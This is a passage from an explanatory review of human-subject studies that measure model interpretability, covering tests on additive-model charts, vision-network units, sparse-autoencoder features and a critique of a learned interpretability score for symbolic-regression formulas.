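| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
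| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The average had replaced some people's ages | 4 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Education appeared twice, under two names | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

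That person had read the curve correctly but didn't ask why the model treated 38-year-olds as special. The same team distinguished more sharply between reading and understanding in a survey of 197 data scientists. The researchers showed about half of the participants charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were just as accurate as the others on questions such as which input was the third most important according to the explanation.

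The rearranged charts lowered participants' confidence that the model was reasonable. But few participants in any group voiced a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and about two-thirds of all participants rated the model ready for deployment. The rearrangement had no detectable effect on suspicions or on readiness ratings. Kaur and colleagues also found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed.

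Users of additive models read the charts more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort than users of SHAP. However, each tool explained a different model, so the comparison is between combinations of model and tool, not the tools alone.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied what makes a curve hard to read. Depending on the type of additive model, the same input can produce a smooth line or a jagged, stepped one. The team generated 1,120 curves from 20 real data sets, selected 144 of them, and had 57 people rate on a nine-point scale how much mental effort the curves took to read. Of five measures of a curve's shape, including its length, the number of kinks (local peaks and troughs) predicted the ratings best, explaining 86.4% of the variance.

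A developer could use this count to choose between two equally accurate additive models. But the 86.4% refers to each curve's average rating from at least twelve people. The count would predict one person's rating less well, because averaging removes the differences between people. The sample also left out weaker chart readers, since 26 of the 83 recruits got at least one of the five screening questions wrong.

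Kruschel and colleagues removed the context from the plots to isolate the effect of shape, so participants judged curves that had no real-world meaning. The number of kinks therefore predicts how tiring a curve looks. Before rating the plots, participants answered some questions with right answers, such as which new input would bring the output to 10, but these served to familiarise them with the plots. The ratings don't show whether people make more mistakes on curves with more kinks.

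### Whether the inputs mean anything to the reader

Researchers usually assume that a model's inputs meet Lipton's condition that each be interpretable on its own. For example, *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* includes an "interpretable input" in its definition of an additive model. Few studies seem to have tested this condition directly with users. The exercise by Kaur and colleagues comes close, because three of its six problems were in the inputs themselves.

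The input for type of employer listed "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as if they were separate groups. The researchers asked each of the eleven participants how this input related to income, and ten answered without mentioning the overlap. Someone who accepts such a chart as correct learns three separate effects for one group of people.

Because the education input is duplicated, the model can split education's effect between two columns, and each column then looks less important than education is. A reader could describe both curves correctly and still underestimate education's importance. As in Lipton's vaccination example, a reader can't always work out what a part means by looking at it alone.

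Eleven people are too few to establish how often data scientists misread inputs, and some may have noticed the overlap without mentioning it. They were also unusually well qualified, and a loan applicant who has never seen the data is less likely to notice that two inputs represent the same thing.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

A topic model sorts a collection of documents by finding groups of words that tend to occur together. It has no predefined list of topics, so the topics it finds may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Chang and colleagues introduced the word-intrusion task in 2009 to test whether they do. Participants see a set of words from one topic plus one word that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder.

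For example, most people shown "saddle, pedal, helmet, chain, mortgage, gears" would pick "mortgage" as the word that doesn't belong. If the topic's own words were instead "saddle, Tuesday, invoice, purple, gears", they would pick "mortgage" about as often as any other word. Accuracy therefore shows whether people can see a shared meaning in the topic's words, without participants having to name it or agree on a name.

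Doshi-Velez and Kim classed this test as a form of forward simulation, because the person has to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. By that reasoning, a test of decomposability is a simulation test applied to one part of the model. This lets the researcher mark answers right or wrong, but it narrows what the test measures. Someone who spots "mortgage" can see what the other five words have in common, but may not know how the topic affects what the model does with a document.

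### Guessing what activates one unit of a network

The parts of an image-recognition network are its units, each of which responds more strongly to some images than to others. Researchers often try to infer what a unit detects from the images that activate it most. In one forced-choice test, a person sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little. They then choose which of two new images activates the unit more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

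Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 units from nine networks. They picked the units at random, which kept them from selecting only impressive ones. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and about 30 people saw each unit. Participants had to pass practice trials, and the test included some obvious questions to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention.

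People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs. They did worse with synthetic images, generated by computer to activate the unit as strongly as possible, for every network that the researchers tested with both kinds of example, even though synthetic images were a well-known way to show what a unit detects. The researchers made no synthetic images for the vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

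The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million images to 400 million, but neither increase made the units easier to understand. Classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, while interpretability scores measured with photographs as examples varied much less and showed no relationship to accuracy. Two of the newest designs scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison.

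The 80% is also less impressive because the two new images were the most extreme ones available, which made the test easier. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with images that were slightly less extreme but still at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples, and almost to the level of guessing with synthetic images. Units that people understood well in the easier test were not reliably well understood in the harder one.

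The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group at the top. This is evidence against the objection that the harder test is unfair because a unit might do one thing for its very top images and another for the rest. So a person who concludes from nine photographs that a unit detects dog snouts may be describing only its most extreme responses, while most of its activations in normal use fall outside that range.

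### An automatic score for units

Testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look.

The program compares each new image with both sets of examples. Write q₊ for the new image that activates the unit strongly and q₋ for the one that doesn't, E₊ and E₋ for the strongly and weakly activating examples, and s for the average similarity between an image and a set. The program calculates how much more each new image resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones:

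Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

It then turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5, and α sets how confident the program is. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating examples and 0.4 to the others, so Δ₊ is 0.2. If the figures for q₋ are 0.45 and 0.5, Δ₋ is −0.05. The difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ is then 0.25, and because it is positive, the program gives the right answer a probability above 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

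These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human answers from 2023 when averaged over each network, and 0.80 for individual units. Each unit's human score came from a limited number of answers, so chance would have limited even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82.

They also predicted how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, and few structural measures for formulas or trees have passed a similar test.

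The program measures only visual resemblance, using a similarity function that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. It has no information about what any unit detects, yet its answers agree with people's about as closely as the noise allows. Participants may therefore have solved much of the task by matching pictures that looked alike, which would be enough to pass the forced-choice test but would show only a limited understanding of the units.

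The score also has the same weakness as the easy test, because it uses each unit's most extreme images. The team applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. By this measure, networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. The human study had included only nine networks, too few to establish this pattern.

### Features extracted by sparse autoencoders

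Many units respond in several unrelated contexts, so a single unit may have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express a layer's activity as a combination of features. It has many features but uses only a few at a time, and researchers hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing. In a language model, one feature might respond to legal terms and another to the names of rivers.

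Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder test to these features, using 56 from a small language model, SmolLM2. In each question, a person saw five short texts. Four activated the feature and had the activating words highlighted. The person had to find the fifth, which had random words highlighted. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Weak activations were harder to interpret, as in the image networks, but accuracy remained well above chance.

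The people answering the questions were the authors, who know better than almost anyone how such features behave. They answered several questions about each feature, so they could also have learned as they went, although they shuffled the order to limit this. On 40 of the features, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, but this was based on only three to five questions per feature. The 65% is probably closer to specialists' performance than to an ordinary reader's.

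Researchers more often give people a written description of the feature and ask them to predict when it will activate. Paulo and Belrose object that this tests the description along with the feature, since a clear feature with a bad description will score poorly. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a description and chose which of two texts activated the feature. The two texts were similar in meaning, so the annotators couldn't rely on the general subject. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and judged on a four-point scale whether each feature would activate on a given passage.

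| Study | Task | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Find the intruder among five texts | 65% | 20% |
| *SAEExplainer* | Choose between two texts | 87% | 50% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Judge a single passage | 90% | 50% |

The differences between these scores are weak evidence of which features are easier to understand. The medical study drew its 30 features from the 60 that an automatic measure had rated most interpretable. Its 90% also comes from averaging the five experts' answers, which cancels out some of their individual mistakes. The 87% is the score for the best of several methods for writing descriptions, tested on texts that activated the feature strongly. Paulo and Belrose, who reported the lowest score, covered the whole range from weak to strong activations.

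Two other studies report agreement instead of accuracy. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 predictions about 30 features from the language model Gemma-2-2B, and their answers matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-5-mini could stand in for human judges. The high match rate supports using it that way, but it doesn't measure how often the annotators or GPT-5-mini were right about the features.

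*From Input to Output* (2026) had two researchers rate how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were. The sample was better than most because it deliberately included features with low, middling and high automatic scores. For 92.5% of the features, the raters agreed on whether the interpretation passed, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.826. But both raters were experienced in this kind of research. A plausible interpretation also may not help anyone predict when the feature will activate. Hase and Bansal found this gap between ratings and usefulness with explanations of whole models.

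These studies are so small partly because of the time and money they require. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants worked out what image features responded to from five example pictures, then predicted the features' activation on other images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for just two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialist knowledge spent about two hours each rating features and neurons. Simple questions on a crowdsourcing site are much cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid five cents for a judgement that took about 15 seconds.

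### From the parts to the whole

Researchers test parts in the hope that people who understand them will understand the model. A small invented network shows how this can fail. Suppose it has three units. One is on when the day is warm, one when it is a weekend and one when it rains. The network predicts a busy day if this score is above zero:

score = 2 × warm + 2 × weekend − 3 × rain

A second network has the same three units, but subtracts 5 for rain instead of 3. On a warm, wet Saturday, the first network's score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so it predicts a busy day. The second's is 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so it predicts a quiet one. Because the units are identical, a person who passes every test of what activates them will pass for both networks, but still can't say what either will predict for that Saturday.

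The forced-choice and intruder tests check what activates a part of the model, but not how that part then affects the model's output. Paulo and Belrose criticize tests based on predicting activations for the same omission, and note that some researchers instead change a feature's activity and check whether a description predicts the effect on the output.

Lipton's definition of decomposability is more demanding, since it also covers the parameters and the calculations. Someone who knows the weights 2, 2 and −3, and what each one does, can work out the answer for the Saturday. If the network had three thousand units, that person could explain any weight and still not finish the sum, so the model would be decomposable without being simulatable.

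Small errors about the parts also add up. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of correctly saying whether any one unit is on, and their mistakes are independent. With ten units, they would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Not every mistake changes the output, but someone who is 90% accurate on each part could still understand the whole poorly.

One way to test whether people understand a real model's features is to replace the features' true activations with values that a person or a language model predicts from their descriptions, and see whether the model still works. If people understood the features, the model's performance should hardly drop. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

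Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, used human participants to compare four methods that explain a text classifier through concepts, which are recurring patterns in the text that the methods discover without human labels. To test the parts, they showed people four pieces of text and asked them to pick the one that didn't share the concept, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. To test the whole, they asked people to use an explanation to predict the classifier's output for beer reviews or news articles.

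| Method | Beer: intruder found | Beer: output predicted | News: intruder found | News: output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept (the team's own) | 75% | 98% | 90% | 87% |
| Cockatiel | 63% | 97% | 77% | 83% |
| ProtoTEx | 50% | 95% | 75% | 78% |
| Concept-Shap | 48% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| No explanation | | 81% | | 71% |

The two tests rank the methods in the same order on the beer reviews and, apart from a tie for last place, on the news articles. This is some evidence that people predict a model's output better when its parts are clearer. But the sizes of the differences don't match. On the beer reviews, people found the intruder about equally often with ProtoTEx and Concept-Shap, yet they predicted the output much better with ProtoTEx. They got half of the ProtoTEx concept questions wrong but still predicted 95% of the outputs.

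Participants may have managed this without understanding the concepts, because they saw an explanation of the same output they were trying to infer. An explanation that highlighted the word "awful" could have revealed the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this kind of leak by testing people on new cases. People were also slightly less confident in their predictions about beer reviews with ProtoTEx's explanations than with no explanation, even though they were right more often.

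None of these experiments compared how well a person understood the parts with how well the same person predicted the model's output. Sun and colleagues came nearest, but they averaged each test's results by method. These averages can show that methods with clearer concepts also tend to produce better predictions, but not whether the people who understand the concepts are the ones who predict the output correctly.

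## A survey that scored the interpretability of mathematical formulas

In 2020, Marco Virgolin and three colleagues surveyed one group of people about one kind of model, mathematical formulas, to test simulatability and decomposability together. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* describes the survey and how the team used the answers to build an interpretability score that a computer can calculate for any formula. A program that searches for accurate formulas could then search for understandable ones at the same time.

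### Length and hand-set weights

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the leaves and operations at the other nodes. The usual measure of a formula's simplicity is its length, the number of variables, constants and operations in the tree. Both x₁ + 3 and sin(cos x) have a length of 3.

Researchers adopted length mostly because formulas tend to grow during an evolutionary search and long ones are more likely to fit the noise in the data. According to Virgolin's team, most earlier work on controlling the complexity of evolved formulas was meant to prevent these two problems, and any benefit to readers was secondary.

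One way to separate x₁ + 3 from sin(cos x) is to give each operation its own weight. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) did this for formulas that control machines, using weights from Eureqa, a commercial symbolic-regression program. The experts who would receive the formulas could also set the weights, based on what they were likely to accept as interpretable. Either way, the weights came from someone's judgement. Virgolin's team wanted to learn them from people's performance, which none of the earlier studies they reviewed had tried.

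### Eight questions per person

The team randomly generated 1,000 formulas with up to four variables, whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the constants 3.14 and 6.28 (roughly π and 2π). The operations included addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, sines and cosines. Each formula was represented as a tree with a maximum depth of four. The team simplified the formulas automatically and rejected uninteresting ones, such as those that always gave the same output.

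They then produced 1,000 simulatability questions and 1,000 decomposability questions about the formulas. Each question had four options, only one correct. Each respondent answered four randomly chosen questions of each type and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

Simulatability questions tested whether people could work out a formula's output. The paper's example is:

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

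Respondents received the values x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28 and chose the closest match to the formula's result from −410, −41, 410 and −20.5. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is the cosine of 3.14, which is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. For formulas with only one variable, respondents instead picked the matching graph.

For the decomposability questions, one variable moved through an interval while any others stayed fixed. Respondents said whether the output stayed within limits, whether it was always defined, whether it was ever zero or whether it was ever negative. The paper's example is:

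5√sin(x − 3.14), as x goes from −1 to 1

The four options combine "bounded" or "not bounded" with "always defined" or "not always defined". When x is above zero, the sine is negative, and a negative number has no real square root, so the formula is not always defined. Where it is defined, the output never exceeds 5, so the correct answer is "bounded but not always defined".

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but people can eliminate some of the answers without calculating the output. In the first example, anyone who knows that a cosine lies between −1 and 1 can rule out −20.5, because dividing 41 by a cosine can't give a result closer to zero than 41 is. In the second, anyone who sees that the output is bounded has only two options left. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had measured simulatability more finely, as the distance between a person's estimate and the model's actual output.

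The team emailed the survey to research groups and departments at their own institutions, aiming to reach both students and staff, and posted it on Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days they received 334 responses containing 2,672 answers. Respondents also described how often they dealt with formulas, how long they had worked or studied in a mathematical field, how complex their usual formulas were and how well they coped with complex ones.

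### Turning answers into a score

With 2,672 answers to 2,000 questions, the average question received about 1.3 answers, far too few to show how hard it was. The team therefore described every formula by four numbers and pooled the answers to all formulas that shared the same four:

- ℓ is the length of the formula.
- n_o is the number of operations.
- n_nao is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots.
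- n_naoc is the number of consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations, such as the sine of a cosine.

This description is the same for x₁ + 3 and x₁ × x₂. It is also the same for sin(x₁ + 3) and √(x₁ × x₂), which each have a length of 4 and two operations, one of them non-arithmetic.

For each group of answers, the team calculated a label, which they called φ:

φ = share of correct answers × average confidence

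Confidence is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 4 becomes 1. Suppose 15 of a group's 20 answers are correct and the average confidence rating is 3.1. The share correct is 0.75 and the rescaled confidence is 0.7, so φ is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, or 52.5%.

The team included confidence because they thought people who doubt their answer probably also doubt their interpretation of the formula. This makes φ a mixture of performance and perceived interpretability, which did not match among the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied.

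Because φ multiplies average accuracy by average confidence, it also doesn't show whether the confident people were the ones who answered correctly. Suppose ten people answer and half are correct, with five giving the top confidence rating and five the lowest. Then φ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 whether the five confident people were all correct or all wrong.

The team discarded any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 groups. Each formula had only about 2.7 answers on average, so a group typically needed around four formulas with identical features to reach ten. This cutoff was most likely to remove unusual combinations of features, and long formulas have more possible combinations than short ones.

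### The four weights

The team fitted an elastic net, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to these 73 data points. They chose a linear model partly so that the score itself would be readable. They gave more influence to groups with uncommon values of φ so that the many groups in the middle of the range would not dominate the fit.

They checked the fit by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they repeatedly set one group aside, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing value. Averaging the weights from these fits gave the final score, as a percentage:

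φ = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

R², the share of the variation in φ that the model accounts for, was 0.506 on the data used for fitting and 0.545 on the groups set aside. Models usually do slightly worse on data they were not fitted to, but with so few groups, the reversal may be chance or a result of how the scores were weighted and averaged. The four features account for about half of the differences between groups. Some of the rest must be noise, because with ten answers a true success rate of 60% can easily be measured as 50% or 70%.

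The weights are easier to understand in combination, because adding an operation also adds length. Each extra addition or multiplication brings in another variable or constant, so length goes up by two and the number of operations by one, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Applying a sine to part of a formula lowers the score by 4.1 points. If the sine goes directly around another non-arithmetic operation, the score drops by 8.6 points, about as much as for nine or ten additions.

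Here are the scores for the two survey examples, the bicycle company's linear formula and a few others:

| Formula | ℓ | n_o | n_nao | n_naoc | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.9 |
| 40 + 3 × temperature − 25 × rain + 10 × weekend | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 73.5 |
| (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 71.2 |
| Any formula with ten arithmetic operations | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 69.9 |
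| sin(cos x) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |
| 5√sin(x − 3.14) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64.4 |

The bicycle formula would still score 73.5 if the company renamed its inputs x1, x2 and x3, because none of the four features depends on what the variables mean.

The table treats sin(cos x) as one composition, but the team's wording allows another reading. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same feature as the maximum length of consecutive compositions. If sin(cos x) counts as a chain of length two, its score falls to 61.7. The two readings also give different counts for sin(cos x₁) + sin(cos x₂), which contains two compositions but no chain longer than the one in sin(cos x). Anyone reusing the score would first need to check how the team's code counts compositions.

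### Is sin(cos x) harder than ten arithmetic operations?

On either reading, the score ranks sin(cos x) below a formula with ten arithmetic operations and eleven variables or constants. Whether that is believable depends on the reader's task and tools. Without a calculator, most people can do ten additions and multiplications, but few can work out the cosine of 2. With a scientific calculator, sin(cos x) takes a couple of key presses, while the arithmetic formula has ten operations where the reader could make a mistake.

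The gap of 3.7 points is also small compared with the model's errors. The team reported a mean weighted absolute error of 26%. Even if this is a relative error, it amounts to about 17 points on a score of 66.

Arithmetic probably seems to reduce interpretability only a little partly because φ doesn't measure response time. If people answer correctly and confidently after ten seconds with one formula and five minutes with another, both formulas get the same φ. In the experiment by Friedler and colleagues, extra operations slowed people down even where their accuracy showed no clear trend.

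The decomposability questions may have made arithmetic look cheaper still. A formula built only from addition, subtraction and multiplication is always defined, and over a finite interval it is always bounded. Anyone who knows this can answer that kind of question correctly whether the formula has three terms or three hundred, without reading any of them. Square roots and divisions are what make the question difficult. (The questions about zeros and negative values don't have this shortcut.)

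The survey probably contained hardly any evidence about long arithmetic formulas. If the team's generator was equally likely to choose any operation, fewer than one in a hundred formulas with ten operations would contain only arithmetic ones. A group of ten answers would have required several such formulas of the same length, so the figure of 69.9 is almost certainly an extrapolation from shorter formulas and from formulas that mix both kinds of operation.

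The score becomes implausible for formulas far from those in the survey. A chain of six nested sines and cosines scores 31.8, while an arithmetic formula with 99 variables, constants and operations scores 34.8, which makes it slightly easier to understand by this measure. A chain of ten sines and cosines scores −2.6, which is impossible for a product of two quantities that can't be negative. No formula can score above 78.9, though the highest values of φ in the survey were around 90%. A straight line through the middle of the data will be inaccurate at both ends, so the score is most useful for comparing small formulas like those the respondents saw.

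### Steering a search with the score

The team then used the score in genetic programming, which starts from a population of random formulas and repeatedly selects, combines and alters the better ones. They ran populations of 1,000 formulas for 100 generations. The program judged each formula by two numbers, its prediction error and a penalty for being hard to understand. One version of the program used the score as its penalty:

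penalty = 0.2ℓ + 0.5n_o + 3.4n_nao + 4.5n_naoc

This leaves out the 79.1, which is the same for every formula and so doesn't affect comparisons. The other version used only length.

With two goals, there is usually no single best formula. Suppose formula A has an error of 20 and a penalty of 5, and formula B has an error of 15 and a penalty of 9. Neither is better on both measures, so the program ranks them equally. A third formula with an error of 25 and a penalty of 7 is worse than A on both, so it ranks lower and is less likely to survive. At the end of a run, the user receives a range of formulas, from simple and rough to complicated and accurate, and picks one.

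The choice of penalty affects which formulas a search favours. For small values of x, the polynomial x − x³/6 closely approximates sin x. The polynomial has a length of 9 when written with multiplications, compared with 2 for sin x, so a search that minimises length strongly favours the sine. Under the learned score, the polynomial has a penalty of 3.8 and the sine has a penalty of 4.3, so the search slightly favours the polynomial.

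The team compared the two versions on 13 data sets, five synthetic and eight real-world, with 50 runs per data set. Each run used 80% of the data to evolve the formulas, 10% to choose the best trade-offs and the last 10% to measure the final errors. At the same level of trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the formulas found with the learned score were as accurate as those found with length, or significantly more accurate.

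This result is about prediction error, which the team tested properly, with repeated runs and data that the search had not seen. But each version of the program defines the trade-off by its own penalty, so formulas at the same level may differ in length. The learned score penalizes arithmetic only lightly, so that version can use more of it, and extra terms often improve the fit. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from longer formulas.

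A smaller comparison a year later showed little difference between searching with the learned score and searching with formula length. Virgolin and colleagues ran both kinds of search 100 times on each of two data sets, with smaller populations and a limit of 25 nodes per formula. On the Boston housing data, average test errors across four levels of trade-off ranged from 21.9 to 25.0 with the learned score and from 22.4 to 24.2 with length, and each had the lower error at two levels. On the German credit data, the errors were the same to two decimal places.

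### The untested claim

In 2020 the team also concluded, from their own inspection, that the formulas found with the learned score were "arguably more interpretable". They did not ask new respondents the same kinds of questions about these formulas, which would have been the natural test, since they already had a website for asking them.

Inspecting the formulas gives only weak evidence of their interpretability, because the search was designed to avoid nested functions. They will contain fewer nested functions than formulas found by a search for short formulas, so they will look better to anyone who already believes that nesting is the main obstacle to understanding. A fair test would compare pairs of equally accurate formulas, one from each search, by measuring how many questions people answer correctly about each.

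The search also applied the score to formulas unlike those in the survey. The evolved formulas could have up to 100 nodes, a limit the team set because they considered anything larger definitely uninterpretable. They could also include exponential and logarithm functions, which the survey's formulas did not. The score treats a logarithm as equivalent to a sine or a square root, an assumption the survey did not test.

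The score also left out part of the work of using an evolved formula, because it covered only the formula itself and not the conversions before and after it. The team rescaled every input to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and fitted a multiplier and a constant to the output of each formula. If the bicycle company used this method, someone who wanted a forecast would have to convert 20 degrees into standard deviations from the average temperature, work through the formula, and then multiply and add to get a number of bikes.

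### Two proxies in one number

The team pooled the answers to the simulatability and decomposability questions, assuming that the two were equally good proxies, and did not report whether the two sets of answers agreed. Pooling would double the number of answers and do little harm if the same formulas were hard on both kinds of question. Otherwise, φ would be an average of two different abilities and might not describe either of them.

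A score for simulatability alone might favour the polynomial approximation x − x³/6 over the sine, while a score for decomposability alone might favour the sine. To find the output at x = 0.5, a person can calculate 0.5 − 0.125/6 ≈ 0.479 by hand, but would struggle to work out the sine of 0.5. On a decomposability question, such as whether the output is ever negative as x goes from 0 to 3, the sine is easier for anyone who remembers that its curve stays above zero until π. For the polynomial, they have to notice that x³/6 exceeds x once x passes about 2.4.

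Pooling can also create differences between groups that have nothing to do with the formulas. Suppose people answer 75% of simulatability questions correctly but only 55% of decomposability questions. A group with eight simulatability answers out of ten would average 71% correct, and a group with two out of ten would average 59%. In groups this small, the mix of questions varies considerably by chance, and the regression may attribute the resulting gap to sines or length.

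The team published the survey's answers, so other researchers can fit the two proxies separately and compare the weights. Splitting the data would leave even fewer answers in each group, often fewer than ten. But researchers could still find out which type of question was harder and whether nesting made both types harder.

Questions about limits and signs are also doubtful measures of decomposability. A survey respondent who correctly says that 5√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded but not always defined has described how the whole formula behaves over an interval, but not what the 5 does or why someone would subtract 3.14. None of the survey's question types covers anything like that.

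The questions measure something closer to simulation over a range of inputs, along with some school mathematics about square roots and division by zero. This ability is useful, because someone who relies on a formula should know which inputs it fails on. But a high φ is better evidence that people can predict a formula's behaviour than that its parts mean anything to them.

### Who the score describes

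The team did not calculate separate scores for experts and beginners because, they explained, they had too few respondents and expertise was unevenly distributed among them. They recruited mainly through universities and a mathematics forum, so the weights presumably reflect the judgments of people who are comfortable with formulas. A reader who has not seen trigonometry since school would probably find a single sine much harder than a few extra additions, and a penalty of 3.4 points may be much too small for them.

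The team also pooled each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people. A respondent who was good at trigonometry raised the share of correct answers in whichever groups they got, and in a group of ten answers, one or two such people can change that share noticeably. The team did not correct for guessing either, and pure guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. Including confidence reduces this problem if guessers say they are unsure.

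A year later, Virgolin and colleagues also noted that when judgements are collected before a search begins, the formulas people judge may not resemble the ones the search produces, so some of the respondents' effort would be wasted. The 2020 survey used random formulas that were not fitted to any data, whereas the evolved formulas had been selected for accuracy. They also criticised existing measures as coarse and not designed for a particular user, and presented a system that learns a separate score for each person.

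### Later uses of the score

That system provided some indirect evidence about the 2020 score. While a search was running, 61 engineering students repeatedly chose the more interpretable of two formulas, and a neural network learned each student's preferences. Virgolin and colleagues then ranked about 9,000 formulas by each student's network, by the 2020 score, and by length. They measured the distance between rankings, which is 0 for identical rankings and averages 1 for unrelated ones.

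| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One student's network and another's | 0.13 |
| A student's network and the 2020 score | 0.20 |
| A student's network and length | 0.25 |

The score was closer than length to the preferences of the students, who, as far as anyone knows, had not helped to create it. But the researchers had trained the network on 100 random formulas labelled with the 2020 score before any student answered, so some of the resemblance was there from the start. On the other hand, the screen showed the size of each formula, which may have pushed students towards the shorter one. The formulas could contain cubes, logarithms and maximums but no sines or cosines, so the score was again being applied to operations it had not been fitted to.

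*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, a 2024 paper by Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, reports that the score was also used in 2023 work by Custode and Iacca, who evolved decision trees for reinforcement learning. The survey had no questions about trees or if-then rules, so its answers provide no basis for deciding how many points to deduct for a branch. Nadizar and colleagues pointed out that the survey was confined to mathematics, and proposed a more general system for users in other fields. They also suggested that data like the survey's could give such a system a starting point before a new user has provided any feedback.

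The score is also available in *pyNSGP*, the team's software for evolving formulas, but users have to switch it on. The default second goal is still length.

Counts of this kind were still common in 2026. Billa and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of non-zero weights in linear models and the number of nodes in trees. They compared models only within the same family, so they did not have to decide how many weights are as hard to understand as one branch. They described these counts as bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a model, but did not measure that effort.

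*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) evaluates formulas with several structural measures. They include the default measure of PySR, a symbolic-regression library, the depth of the tree, the number of operations, and a count that gives harder operations more weight. Another measure adds up the sizes of all the subtrees in a formula, which penalises deep nesting of any kind. The subtrees of sin(cos x) have sizes 3, 2 and 1, so its total is 6, while an arithmetic formula with ten operations has a total of at least 79. By this measure sin(cos x) is far simpler, whereas the 2020 score ranks the two formulas in the opposite order.

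## Surveys that ask people which model they understand better

Researchers can also show people two formulas and ask which one they find more interpretable, instead of asking questions with right answers as the 2020 survey did. Each choice takes a few seconds, and researchers don't have to write or mark test questions. They also don't have to define interpretability, because each person applies their own definition.

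The argument for asking people which model they understand better is that understanding depends on the observer. A chemist may easily read a formula containing a logarithm, while a lawyer may have to look up what a logarithm is. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares explanations to beauty because the person who receives an explanation judges its quality and success. A test shows whether someone reached the right answer, but only that person can report whether they felt confused while working it out. A test also covers only the abilities that its designer thought to include.

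One argument against these surveys is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* recommends empirical tests because people overestimate how well they grasp complex things, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. If people have this illusion about models, they will say they understand a model better when it looks clear, whether or not anyone can predict what it does.

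### Learning one person's preferences during the search

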